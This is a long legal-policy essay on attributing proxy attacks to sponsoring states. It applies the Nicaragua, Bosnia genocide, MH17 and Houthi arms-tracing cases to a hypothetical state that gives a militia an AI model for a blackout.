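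Because the charge was so grave, the Court required evidence that was "fully conclusive". Much of the best evidence was in Belgrade, and the Court did not grant Bosnia's requests for unedited copies of certain official documents. One judge disagreed sharply, arguing in an opinion attached to the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2007) that the Court should have demanded the records of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council or else drawn inferences more freely from their absence. The judge also preferred the overall control test for cases in which the state and the group share the aim of committing international crimes. A victim of an AI-assisted attack would have the same difficulty getting evidence, since the sponsor keeps the training data and the messages to the militia.

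The Court also found that Serbia was not complicit. It treated complicity as much the same as aid or assistance under the general law in Article 16, and it was not convinced that Belgrade had supplied the killers while clearly aware that genocide was about to happen or under way. Nobody had conclusively shown that Belgrade learned of the decision to kill the men when the Bosnian Serb officers made it.

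The Court did find that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Serbia's leaders could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk, they had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government did, and they did nothing. Bosnia had to show only that Serbia had means to try to stop the killing and plainly did not use them, not that trying would certainly have worked. Yet Bosnia received no compensation, because the Court could not be sufficiently certain that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried. The remedy for this breach was a declaration that Serbia had broken its obligation.

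The two judgments treat a state's unused power in opposite ways. In 1986 the American power to cut off the contras did not amount to control, because Washington had not used it to direct them. In 2007 Serbia breached its duty to prevent genocide by not using its influence. So a state that runs a model for a militia on its own servers does not control the militia's operations merely because it can shut the model down at any time. If the militia is about to commit genocide, however, the state must switch the model off. A state that has handed over the weights has fewer ways to stop the militia, though it may still have money and political influence.

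### Three versions of the blackout

In the invented example, State A gives a militia an AI model that helps it black out a city in State B. The table assumes that State B can prove the facts and that the blackout would be unlawful if State A itself had caused it.

| What State A does | Is the blackout State A's act under effective control? | Under overall control? | Is State A in the wrong for its own part? |
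|---|---|---|---|
| Hands the weights to the militia | No | No | Probably, as intervention; use of force is unsettled |
| Hands over the weights and sends operators who choose the targets | Probably | Yes, if the militia is an organised armed group | Yes |
| Publishes the weights for anyone | No | No | Probably not, unless publication was a cover |

State A tunes the model, gives its weights to the militia and pays for the servers. The CIA did more than this for the contras and still did not control their operations. The overall control test does not help State B much either, since it requires a part in organising or planning the fighting as well as money and equipment. State B's best argument is that tuning a model on the control software of power stations is a way of planning attacks on power stations. The argument would be stronger if State A had used data from the stations the militia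 hit. No international court has considered this argument.

State A would still have to answer for the handover. Under the International Court of Justice's 1986 reasoning, State A intervenes unlawfully if, to coerce State B, it supports an armed band that wants to overthrow State B's government. If the militia has a smaller aim, State B would have to show the coercion another way. State A might say that it supplied civilian software, much as the United States relabelled its aid to the contras as humanitarian. But the Court held that humanitarian aid escapes condemnation only if its purpose is to relieve suffering and it goes to everyone in need. A model trained on power stations and given to one militia would meet neither condition.

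Whether State A also used force is less certain. In 1986 the court held that arming and training a rebel force was a use of force but that paying it was not, and supplying a model could resemble either. A model that State A has tuned to attack power stations resembles a weapon, while a general assistant that the militia also uses for its accounts is closer to money. It is also unclear whether a blackout counts as force at all. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, notes in a March 2026 article that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences, such as deaths, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. By that test, two days without electricity might qualify, particularly if people died.

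**Weights and operators.** Now State A also sends intelligence officers, who sit with the militia and decide which substations to shut down. The officers are organs of State A, so it answers for their conduct under Article 4. The militia members who carry out their choices are probably acting under State A's direction, which would make it responsible for their conduct under Article 8. In the 1986 judgment, selecting targets was not enough, but the abuses in that case, such as killing prisoners, were separate from the choice of a military target. Here the wrong is the shutdown of a civilian power supply, which the officers themselves direct. They must actually choose the targets, because according to Chatham House, merely suggesting them does not meet the threshold.

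The tests lead to different results if the militia later uses the same access to disable a hospital without telling the officers. Under effective control, only the militia is responsible for the attack. Under overall control, State A also answers for it because it helped to plan the militia's campaign. The overall control test applies only if the militia is sufficiently organised, which a scattered group of volunteers on a messaging app would not be.

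The officers might also leave the choice to the model, telling it to cause the greatest disruption and letting it find the substations. Marques argues that international law should judge AI operations by their reasonably foreseeable effects, because nobody may be able to reconstruct what was intended. On that view, State A should answer for a predictable error by a system its own officers run. But Marques is writing about states that use AI themselves, and his argument does not extend easily to a state that only hands over model weights. In the 1986 judgment, what the United States knew about the contras' abuses was relevant to whether its own support was lawful, but that knowledge did not make the abuses American acts.

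**Open release.** A laboratory belonging to State A publishes the weights, and the militia downloads them, as anyone can. State A has given no instructions and taken no part in organising the militia, so neither test is met. This is also hard to call intervention, because State A has not chosen to support anyone in particular. If a private company publishes the model, State A's connection to the militia is weaker still, because a company's conduct is not normally attributed to the state.

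A state could use publication to disguise a handover. If State A published a model tuned to the controllers in State B's grid, and its officers had told the militia when to look for it, a court should treat the publication as a handover. State B would need the officers' messages to prove it. It is unsettled whether due diligence requires a state to act when it learns that a model published from its territory is being used in attacks.

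### Whether to lower the threshold

According to Chatham House, some critics want a lower threshold for cyber operations because groups can now buy hacking tools cheaply, without a state's help. Some would apply overall control to cyber operations generally, while others propose "soft control", an even lower threshold. During an armed conflict, overall control may already be enough, since Chatham House reports that lawyers generally accept it for violations of the laws of war. The 2007 judgment conflicts with that view, so the outcome of a wartime case against State A might depend on which court heard it.

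If militias can get capable models without a state's help, a state's gift of a model is weaker evidence that the state runs the militia than a gift of tanks was. The argument from cheap tools therefore supports less than it seems to. At one stage the contras could not carry out their most significant operations without American support, and even that dependence did not make their acts attributable to the United States. A militia that could replace State A's model in an afternoon is much less dependent. The overall control test would not help State B if State A only handed over a model, because that test also requires the sponsor to help organise or plan the militia's actions. Only something like soft control would help, and it would need a threshold for how much influence is enough.

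There are good reasons to keep the threshold for attribution high. Attribution makes the state responsible for everything the proxy does within the test, including acts the state opposed. In the most serious cases it can also lead to war, because a proxy's armed attack counts as the state's own and the victim may respond with force. Attackers in cyberspace plant false trails, and a lower threshold would let a government act on weaker evidence, possibly against the wrong country. Under a high threshold, sponsors can still be held responsible for their own conduct, as the United States was in 1986.

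The weakness in this defence is compensation. A state that answers only for its own part may owe little or nothing for what the proxy did, as Bosnia found. Attribution would make it much easier for the victims of the blackout to claim compensation from State A. That is probably the best reason to loosen the test for states that help plan a campaign but stay out of individual operations.

Chatham House doubts that states will change the rules soon. Agreement would take years, and the governments that benefit from working through proxies have no reason to want it. It suggests that holding states responsible for harbouring and inciting hackers on their territory might work better. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on financial crime, as a possible model. Listing countries that shelter hackers would not require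 proof of who gave an order.

### Due diligence at home and abroad

The duty not to harbour has its roots in *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without its knowledge and it had not warned the ships. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. It also allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the territory where the proof lay.

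In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations extended the idea to cyberspace. One of the group's eleven norms is that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for digital operations that break international law. According to Chatham House, the group also said that states must not use proxies to commit such acts and should seek to ensure that non-state groups do not use their territory to commit them.

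The norms are voluntary, but states disagree over whether the duty behind the territorial norm is binding law. The European Union, the African Union and most governments say it is. The United States is among those that say it is not, and its position matters particularly for AI because so many of the companies that host models and rent out chips are American. If the duty is binding, Ukraine could have invoked it to ask Washington to see that Hugging Face cut off the hackers once CERT-UA had published its findings on LAMEHUG. On the American view, Washington would have had no legal duty to act.

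Even governments that accept the duty disagree about what it requires. Some think a state must actually know of the harm, while others think it is enough that the state should have known. They also disagree about whether the state must take preventive steps or only act to stop harm that has begun. The duty is to make reasonable efforts, so a poor country with few investigators owes less than a rich one. France and Switzerland have said that a victim state may take countermeasures over a breach.

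As courts and governments usually state it, the duty covers harm that comes from a state's own territory, and it does not clearly cover what a state supplies abroad. If the militia runs its model on servers in State A, State A has to act once it knows. If the militia moves the weights to servers in a third country, the duty falls on that country. State B could argue that State A's territory was still used because State A's engineers tuned the model there, but the attack would have come from elsewhere, and no one has established that the duty extends that far.

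Some duties do apply to a state's actions abroad. The International Court of Justice has said that the duty to prevent genocide applies to a state "wherever it may be acting or may be able to act". The Geneva Conventions oblige states to ensure respect for the laws of war, which Chatham House reads as a due diligence obligation on all states. In 1986 the Court treated the duty to ensure respect as a general principle that did not depend on the treaties. Neither duty would help State B after a peacetime blackout. State B would have to rely on the rules against intervention and force, and show that State A supplied the militia in order to coerce State B.

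### Getting a sponsor into court

All of this assumes that a court can hear the case. The International Court of Justice has jurisdiction only over states that have consented, either by a general declaration or through a treaty that sends disputes to it. By 1984 the United States had given both kinds of consent. But its declaration excluded certain disputes under multilateral treaties, so the judges could not apply the UN Charter directly and decided the questions of force and intervention under customary law instead.

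The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument in November 1984 and withdrew from the case. In a letter of January 1985 it called the ruling "clearly and manifestly erroneous as to both fact and law". The Court continued without the United States, as its rules allow, after satisfying itself that Nicaragua's claims were well founded. Nicaragua asked for at least $370.2 million. The judges held that the United States owed reparation and left the amount for later.

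The United States never complied with the International Court of Justice's judgment. The Reagan administration said it would ignore the verdict, as the Macau Daily Times recounts, and the United States used its veto in the UN Security Council to block enforcement. According to *Nicaragua v. United States*, an encyclopaedia entry on the case, Violeta Chamorro's Nicaraguan government later withdrew the claim. The United States had by then ended its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction, so another country could not sue it in the same way today.

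Sudan did not even get a judgment when it sued the United Arab Emirates in March 2025 over support for the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that has fought Sudan's army since April 2023. Sudan accused the RSF of genocide against the Masalit, a people of West Darfur, and the Emirates of arming the group. The Emirates deny supporting the RSF and called the case "political theatre", according to Dawn's *ICJ throws out Sudan genocide case against UAE*.

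Sudan's legal strategy was sensible, because the Bosnian case had shown that a sponsor can breach the Genocide Convention without controlling the killers. Sudan first asked the Court to order the Emirates to ensure that armed units they directed or supported committed no genocide, in words very close to an order the Court made against Yugoslavia in 1993. A week before the hearing, Sudan instead asked the Court to order the Emirates to refrain from complicity, which would make them answer only for their own conduct.

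The judges did not rule on any of this. When the Emirates joined the Genocide Convention in 2005, they entered a reservation to Article IX, the clause that sends disputes to the Court. In *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), Sudan argued that the reservation was too vague to exclude the case because it left out the article's words about a state's responsibility for genocide. The Court answered that the article counts such disputes among those over the Convention's interpretation, application or fulfilment, all of which the reservation covered. Sudan also argued that such a reservation defeats the Convention's purpose. The Court disagreed because the reservation affected only how disputes are settled, not the ban on genocide.

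The judges voted fourteen to two to refuse the emergency measures Sudan wanted, and nine to seven to remove the case from their list. They added that the Emirates remained responsible for any breach whether or not a court could hear the claim.

State B would probably meet the same barrier sooner. No treaty gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about cyber operations in general, and a government that denies sponsoring a militia is unlikely to consent to a trial. Chatham House knows of no cyber dispute between states that has yet reached an international court. The Security Council is no easier a route, since its permanent members can use their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on North Korea that described in detail the attacks by the country's Lazarus hacking group.

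Without a court, State B has to decide for itself whether State A broke the law. It doesn't need a judge's approval before taking countermeasures, but it takes them at its own risk. If it freezes State A's assets and State A turns out not to have supplied the militia, the freeze is itself unlawful, and State A has a claim against State B.

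## Flight MH17: tracing a supplied missile launcher

A victim that retaliates is less likely to hit the wrong state if it can prove where the proxy's weapon came from. Investigators did this for Flight MH17, a Malaysia Airlines jet flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. A missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. All 298 people on board died, 80 of them children, according to the Dutch government's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026). Ukraine's army was fighting separatists in the area, who called their territory the Donetsk People's Republic (DPR). Russia still denies any part in the attack.

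The Joint Investigation Team was a group of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. It concluded that the missile came from a Buk, an anti-aircraft system whose launcher is a tracked vehicle with its own radar, and that the launcher belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade in Kursk. No single piece of evidence linked the wreckage to the brigade.

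### What hit the plane, and from where

Four men stood trial in the Netherlands over the attack. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) gives the judges' view of what each kind of evidence established.

The judges identified the weapon from fragments that must have come from it, because they were in victims' bodies or stuck in the wreckage. One, from the body of a crew member in the cockpit, had part of a bow-tie shape found only in the newer type of Buk warhead. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, objected that at 5.7 grams the piece was too light, since bow-tie pieces start out at 8.1 grams. But when experts set off a warhead in a test, some bow-tie pieces broke up and ended at 2.5 grams. A green lump in the groove of a cockpit window also matched the base plate of a Buk missile, and a coiled strip of metal in the frame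 matched the missile's sliding panel.

None of this showed whose Buk it was, because Ukraine had them too, so the investigators needed to find the launch site. A man in the town of Torez had photographed a smoke trail from his balcony at 16:25, and forensic experts examined his camera and memory card. Two more photographs, from the town of Snizhne, showed the trail from another angle. The lines of sight from the two towns crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory.

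A witness known as M58, who had fought for the DPR, was near that spot. He heard a tracked vehicle, saw a missile go up and then saw a Buk launcher with one missile missing. His accounts varied on times and distances, and the court gave those details little weight. It believed his account of the launch, and of how his comrades' joy at hitting what they thought was a military aircraft turned to horror. Satellite images taken before and after the attack showed a new dark patch in the field, with tracks over three metres wide leading into it.

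Almaz-Antey argued that the missile had come from near another village, Zaroshchenske. The defence suggested that a Ukrainian crew there had been aiming at an Air India airliner. Dutch and Belgian experts found that Almaz-Antey's method was not transparent, so nobody could check its result. The Air India plane was also out of range by then, and a radar pointed at it could not have picked up MH17. The judges added that Russian authorities had repeatedly put forward evidence that proved to be forged or showed signs of tampering.

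### From the field back to Kursk

On the morning of the attack, separatists said on the phone that a Buk was on its way and had to go to "Pervomaiske". Ukraine's security service had recorded many of the calls the court heard. The phones of the men escorting the launcher connected to masts along the road in a sequence that matched what they were saying.

Bystanders had filmed and photographed the launcher on the same road. It went through Donetsk, Makiivka, Zuhres and Torez on a Volvo flatbed lorry with a white cab, then drove south from Snizhne under its own power. In the Makiivka video it carried four missiles. In a video filmed in Luhansk early the next morning, one was missing.

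One defendant, Oleg Pulatov, said the calls were a trick to make the enemy believe there was a working Buk. The court found this totally implausible because a Buk had driven to the field and fired. The defence argued more convincingly that the Ukrainian service that supplied much of the evidence was working for one side in the war. The judges answered that experts from uninvolved countries had found no sign of tampering, and that nobody could have faked so many kinds of evidence so quickly and consistently. The calls are convincing because they agree with the fragments and the bystanders' pictures, which would have been much harder for an intelligence service to arrange.

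The court found that DPR fighters brought the launcher from Russia during the night before the attack and quickly returned it afterwards. The link to a particular brigade comes from the investigators. Bellingcat, a group that works from public images and social media, identified a vehicle in *MH17* (2016) that it called "Buk 3×2" because one digit of its number was illegible. In May 2018 the investigation team reached the same brigade. According to Hromadske's *5 Years Since MH17 Downing*, the team matched the launcher filmed in Ukraine to one in footage of Russian military convoys on public roads near the border from 23 to 25 June 2014. The team later found the brigade's transport orders, which show that three convoys left Kursk for the Ukrainian border in June and July, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023).

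### Who sent it, and who fired it

The investigators traced the decision-making further into the Russian government than they had expected. The separatists had asked for anti-aircraft weapons with a longer range, and officials discussed the request at the presidential office in Moscow in the second half of June. In recorded calls, Russian officials said that such decisions rested with the president. One decision was delayed a week because "there is only one who makes a decision" and that person was in France, where President Putin was attending the D-Day commemorations.

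The Prosecution Service said there were strong indications that Putin approved the supply. But it is not known whether the request mentioned a Buk, and Putin had immunity as head of state anyway. The investigation team was also given the names of three officers said to be crew members or their supervisors, but it did not publish them because no other source confirmed the officers' involvement.

In February 2023 the team suspended its work and brought no new charges. It could not establish who was in the launcher, what their orders were or why they fired. The remaining evidence was in Russia, which denied ever sending a Buk to eastern Ukraine. A prosecutor said the findings could still help in cases against the Russian state, which don't require proof of an individual's guilt.

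### Three bodies, three tests

In November 2022, the Hague court convicted Igor Girkin, the DPR's defence minister, and two of his subordinates, Sergei Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko, of murder and of causing the aircraft to crash. It sentenced them in their absence to life imprisonment and ordered them to pay relatives more than €16 million. The judges thought that whoever fired mistook the plane for a military one, but this was no defence because the accused had no right to shoot down any aircraft.

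Dubinskiy and Kharchenko had organised the launcher's journey. The case against Girkin, the defence minister, was harder because there was no proof that he knew of this launcher before it was fired. The court convicted him because he had authority over the use of such weapons and he accepted that his side used them against aircraft. It acquitted Pulatov, who knew about the launcher and did not object, but had no power to overrule Dubinskiy's order.

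The court also found that Russia had overall control of the DPR from mid-May 2014, because Russia supplied money, arms and training, influenced the choice of leaders and helped to coordinate the fighting. The court needed this finding only to decide whether the war was international. Soldiers in such a war can have immunity for acts of combat, but Russia denied that the DPR's fighters were its own, so the accused could not claim immunity.

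Just Security's *Dutch Court, in Life Sentences* points out that a criminal court in one country cannot rule on another state's liability. The judges said only that others who helped provide the launcher bore at least moral responsibility.

The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, could rule on Russia itself. Australia and the Netherlands had brought a case there in March 2022 under the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. Article 3 bis bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia stopped taking part in 2024, and on 12 May 2025 the council found by a large majority that Russia had broken this rule. This was the council's first decision on the substance of a dispute between states. The council was due to consider reparation next, according to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules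 Russia responsible for downing MH17*.

On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths and for the further suffering that its denials and obstruction of the investigations caused the relatives. According to the American Society of International Law, the judges unanimously found that Russia had "effective control" over the DPR and its neighbour in Luhansk. In human rights law this phrase refers to control of territory, which determines whether a state owes human rights duties to people there. The International Court of Justice applied a different test to the contras.

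The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the separatists as well as for its own soldiers, so it did not have to decide who fired the missile. The Netherlands therefore did not have to identify the crew, which the investigators had been unable to do. The judges left compensation for later. Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and the Kremlin's spokesman said of the ruling, "we consider it void", as *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine* reports.

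### Russia's appeal

Russia appealed the ICAO Council's ruling to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. Foysal (2025) notes in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* that this is the first such appeal to concern the merits of a council decision. Earlier ones were about preliminary objections.

One of Russia's arguments is that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). Article 89 preserves states' freedom of action in war. The argument is odd because Russia denied being in the war, although the article also covers neutral states.

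The crew has not been identified, and that could matter again. If the judges accept that Russian soldiers fired the missile, Russia is responsible for their actions, as it is for those of any state organ. If they think separatists may have fired it, they may ask whether Russia had effective control of the launch, and nobody has established who gave the order.

In June 2026 the case was still at the written stage and Russia's first full submission was due soon, according to РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026), the Russian state news agency's interview with the head of the foreign ministry's legal department. In November the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the case had moved on to the merits and the ICAO decision was frozen. ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), from another state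 agency, also quotes her complaint that the investigators had ignored Ukraine's role. Zakharova is right about the freeze, since the Convention suspends such decisions during an appeal. For now the relatives have an award against three men whom Russia will not extradite.

### Why a weapon does not count as "funds"

Ukraine had also sued Russia at the International Court of Justice in 2017 for arming the separatists. It sued under a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism, and presented the downing of MH17 as one of the terrorist acts. Both countries were parties to the treaty, which lets the Court hear disputes about it. The treaty defines funds as "assets of every kind", and Ukraine argued that this included weapons.

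The Court disagreed in its judgment of 31 January 2024 in *Ukraine v. Russia*. It read "funds" as resources that someone provides or collects for their monetary or financial value. Gold, oil or cryptocurrency can qualify, but weapons and training camps do not, because they are means of committing the act. The rest of the treaty, which covers subjects such as bank secrecy and freezing assets, supported this reading. The supply of the launcher therefore fell outside the case, and the judges did not need to decide whether shooting down MH17 was terrorism.

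The Court ruled against Russia on one narrower point, finding that it had violated the treaty by failing to investigate people whom Ukraine accused of financing the armed groups. The Court ordered no compensation.

The line is awkward in practice, because a sponsor provides funds by giving a group money to buy a launcher, but not by delivering the launcher itself. Model weights would probably not count as funds, because in the blackout example State A gave its militia a model to attack with, not to sell. Free use of State A's own servers also looks like a means of attack. A payment by State A's officials to a cloud company for the militia's servers could well count as funds, and so might a gift of chips or cloud credits for the militia to resell. No court has tested any of this.

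Even then, the treaty would help State B little. The Court held in 2019 that it does not cover financing by a state as such, though states must act against anyone who finances terrorism, including their own officials. The attack must also meet the treaty's definition of terrorism, generally an act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians, and a blackout might not. The treaty could have brought a sponsor before the Court without its fresh consent, but it is of almost no use against one that supplies a model.

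### Would the same methods trace a model?

The investigators could trace the Buk largely because few such launchers existed, only armed forces had them, and this one had a number and other distinguishing marks. It was also too big to hide on a public road.

| | Buk launcher | Published weights | Privately supplied weights | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare? | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
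| Held only by states? | Yes | No | No, companies have them too | No |
| Marked? | Number, visible wear | Traits of the original model, the same in every copy | The same, unless the supplier marks each copy | Account and payment records |
| Seen on the way in and out? | Filmed both ways | Perhaps a download record | Perhaps a transfer record | The provider's logs |

A test of model provenance would identify the type of model for State B, roughly as the bow-tie fragment identified the type of weapon for the Hague court. In 2014 only two armies in the area had Buks, so the launch site and the route could show which army the launcher came from. But if the model is published, anyone with suitable computers could be the source.

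Private weights are closer to the Buk. If the militia had a model that its maker had never released, State B could narrow its suspects to the maker and anyone the maker had given it to. But State A could say that someone had stolen the model, and this would be easier to believe than the theft of a Buk because copying weights leaves the original in place. Marking each copy would help, but a sponsor that wants to deny its involvement has no reason to mark copies that could incriminate it.

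Firing a Buk takes a highly trained crew, which also makes it more likely that Russian soldiers were inside. A capable AI model reduces the skill its user needs, so a sophisticated attack is weaker evidence of who was behind it. A Buk is built to shoot down aircraft, so its supplier can hardly claim to have intended another use. The supplier of a general-purpose model could plausibly claim that, though much less so if State A had trained the model on power stations.

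Unlike a missile launcher moving by road, model weights can be transferred without any bystander seeing them. The only witnesses may be the companies whose networks or servers carried the weights, and State A can avoid those companies by using its own machines. The MH17 investigation stopped where only Russia had the records. Investigators tracing a model could reach that point almost at once.

State B might have better access to the model than the MH17 investigators had to the launcher, which was on its way back to Russia within a day. They had to work from pictures of it. A militia may keep its model on a server for months, and if State B seizes the server, it can examine the model, including what the custom training taught it to do. State B can also intercept the militia's calls. The DPR's commanders discussed their Buk in calls that Ukraine was recording, and a militia waiting for a model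 from State A may be just as careless.

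## Iranian drones and missiles in Houthi hands

Iran has armed the Houthis, a movement from northern Yemen, for more than a decade, whereas Russia's Buk launcher was in Ukraine for about a day. UN investigators publicly traced Houthi missiles and drones to Iran in January 2018, long enough ago to see whether identifying a sponsor changes its behavior.

The Houthis seized Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in September 2014, and Saudi Arabia began bombing them the following March. On 14 April 2015 the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo in Resolution 2216, which requires every state to take the necessary measures to prevent the direct or indirect supply of arms to certain named people and anyone acting for them, including the Houthi forces. Tehran admits supporting the Houthis politically but denies helping them obtain weapons, according to TRENDS MENA.

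Under the embargo's wording, a state is in breach if it fails to prevent a transfer, so investigators need to show that a weapon left Iran after April 2015, but not which official sent it.

### A missile at Riyadh airport

On the evening of 4 November 2017, the remains of a ballistic missile fell inside the grounds of Riyadh's international airport. UN-appointed experts monitoring the embargo examined them two weeks later and published their analysis in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2018).

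The experts first had to consider whether the Houthis had modified one of Yemen's own missiles. Yemen had bought Scud-type missiles before the war, and the brigades that operated them had sided with the Houthis, whose spokesman said that Yemeni specialists were modifying old missiles. Iran gave the Panel the same explanation in a letter, The Jordan Times reported. But Yemen's Scuds could fly about 600 kilometres, and this missile had flown roughly 1,000. The experts concluded that nobody could have lightened a Scud enough, or made its engine powerful enough, to cover the difference.

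The debris also had the wrong layout for a Scud of that type. Its fuel and oxidiser tanks were in reverse order, an arrangement known in short-range missiles only from the obsolete Scud-A and Iran's Qiam-1. Like the Qiam-1, the missile had no tail fins. Three of the housings for its steering vanes carried a mark very similar to the logo of Shahid Bagheri Industries, an Iranian company. Uneven welding suggested that the missile had arrived in sections for Houthi engineers to assemble. The Panel found that the makers of the Qiam-1 had almost certainly built the missile as a lighter version of the Qiam-1 with a longer range.

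Yet the Panel had "no evidence as to the identity of the supplier" or of any middleman. It wrote to Iran several times and visited in January 2018, but Iran never explained how the parts had left its custody. The Panel therefore found that Iran had failed to take the measures the embargo required. The reasoning resembles the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which held Albania responsible for mines because it must have known about them, regardless of who had laid them.

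Saudi Arabia, a party to the war, held the debris, which is a fair reason for caution. But the Panel applied its rules of evidence to both sides. It made no finding about the Houthis' explosive boats because what it had seen did not meet its standards, and it criticised the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia's ally, for denying it proper access to evidence.

### Drone parts in a lorry

The same report covers the Qasef-1, a drone that carries an explosive charge to its target. On 27 November 2016, a checkpoint near the Yemeni city of Ma'rib stopped a lorry registered in Dubai. The lorry was carrying parts for at least six complete Qasef-1s and for up to 24 more.

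Eleven days earlier, Emirati forces had recovered a crashed Qasef-1 at Aden airport with the serial number 22-122-39. Serial numbers from the lorry included 22-122-33, 22-122-34 and 22-122-38. The crashed drone and those on the lorry therefore seem to belong to one production series, although governments supplied these numbers to the Panel.

The Qasef-1 was virtually identical to the Ababil-T, a drone made by an Iranian state-owned company. Transferring the parts from Iran before the embargo began in April 2015 would not have broken it. The Panel found that at least two of the components had reached Iran only after that date, so they must have reached Yemen later still. The buyer of one had paid through a broker and an account in a third country, which the Panel took as a sign of deliberate concealment.

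The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2025) describes a later, larger seizure, in June 2025, of more than 750 tons of weapons and ammunition, including Iranian-type cruise missiles, with manuals in Farsi and Iranian police DNA kits. When it wrote its report, the Panel had not inspected the cargo and had no arms expert. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that sends investigators to examine captured weapons, provides better evidence. It has documented missile kits whose assembly labels use Iran's names for the missiles instead of the Houthis', according to The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech* (2026).

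None of this makes Houthi attacks the acts of Iran, because parts and serial numbers are evidence of supply, not of instructions or control.

### From supplied weapons to home-made ones

The best account of how this kind of support changes over time is *Beyond the Axis* (2026), a study of the armed groups Iran backs by the Century Foundation, an American research institute. Its researchers interviewed more than 250 people and compiled records of intercepted cargo. They describe a five-stage "capability ladder": Cultivate, Fight, Strike, Build and Expand.

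Iran's Revolutionary Guards begin by courting many possible partners. In Yemen they cultivated politicians, businessmen and southern separatists as well as the Houthis. Well-informed Yemenis told the researchers that after the Houthis' first war with the Yemeni government in 2004, the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, decided to train and arm them.

Iran gives military training to groups that look useful, but most never get beyond that stage. Afghan and Pakistani recruits whom Iran sent to Syria received basic training and dangerous postings. A trusted few groups receive complete long-range weapons. The Houthis received them after taking Sana'a, and later learned to build drones themselves from parts anyone can buy. According to the Panel, two Houthi engineers reportedly travelled to Somalia to train al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, in adapting drones.

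Iran began teaching its proxies to make weapons because blockades kept stopping finished ones. When Israel cut off shipments to Gaza, Iran trained engineers from Hamas, the Palestinian group, for months, and they went home with blueprints. The Century Foundation's researchers see a similar shift in Yemen. Complete Iranian weapons fell from 37.5 per cent of the items intercepted on their way to the Houthis in the first year of the war to under 14 per cent in 2024. The true shift may be larger, because parts hidden in ordinary containers are harder for patrols and customs officers to find than a boatload of missiles.

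| Stage | What the sponsor gives | What investigators can find | What that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Money and contacts | Meetings, payments | Interest in the group |
| Fight | Training | Trainees' accounts, travel records | Support for the group |
| Strike | Complete weapons | Design, makers' marks, serial numbers | Where the weapon came from, sometimes when |
| Build | Designs and instruction | Commercial parts in a familiar design | Past teaching, but little about present supply |
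| Expand | Possibly nothing directly | A design passed on by another group | A chain that may lead back to the sponsor |

Physical evidence is therefore strongest when the sponsor hands over whole weapons, and it gets weaker with each later stage. In the Qasef-2K, a newer relative of the drones in the lorry, about 60 per cent of the components and materials come from China and around 15 per cent from Iran. An investigator who traces its engine will probably end up at a Chinese factory that sells to anyone.

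Investigators may trace a drone's parts successfully and still not reach the sponsor. In October 2024 a drone hit a retirement home in Herzliya, Israel. Investigators traced its engine to a Lebanese man with a company in Barcelona, who had bought parts for Hezbollah in small orders, using the identities of football tourists from the Gulf. They believe he bought enough for 1,500 to 2,000 drones, and in March 2026 he was sentenced to six and a half years in prison. The trace identified a private buyer but did not show what Iran had sent.

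A drone's design is still evidence of a link to Iran. The Century Foundation's researchers argue that a group with Ababil-T drones has almost certainly had contact with Iran's network. A group can also be further along in producing some weapons than others. The Houthis, for example, build drones but still receive kits for advanced missiles. The researchers also found that groups able to build their own weapons remain tied to Iran because they need its money and technology and have few other allies, so sponsorship can continue after the physical evidence of it is gone.

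### A model on the same ladder

An AI model could follow a similar course. Suppose State A, the sponsor in the blackout example, first runs a model on its own servers for its militia. Later it hands over weights tuned on power-station software and teaches the militia's engineers to tune a model. Two years after that, the engineers download a newer open-weight model and tune it themselves.

If investigators seized the militia's computers early on, they might find connections to State A's servers, or an unusual model that few others possess. By the end, they would find a publicly available model that the militia had altered. Tracing it to its publisher would help them about as little as tracing the Qasef-2K's engine to its factory. Any remaining evidence of State A's involvement would be in what it taught the militia. For example, the militia might have reused State A's training examples, some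 of which might come from documents that only State A held.

The AI case is harder for investigators in two ways. First, the Houthis need a new engine for every drone, so there is always another shipment to seize. The militia can copy its model for free and needs more supplies only if it wants better hardware or rented computing power. Second, a group with AI can skip stages by downloading a capable model on its first day, while the Houthis took about a decade to go from their first outside training to building attack drones. If the militia could have managed alone, it is difficult to say what State A's help contributed. Knowledge of a particular grid's control systems is harder to get than a model, though, so investigators would do better to look for the source of that knowledge.

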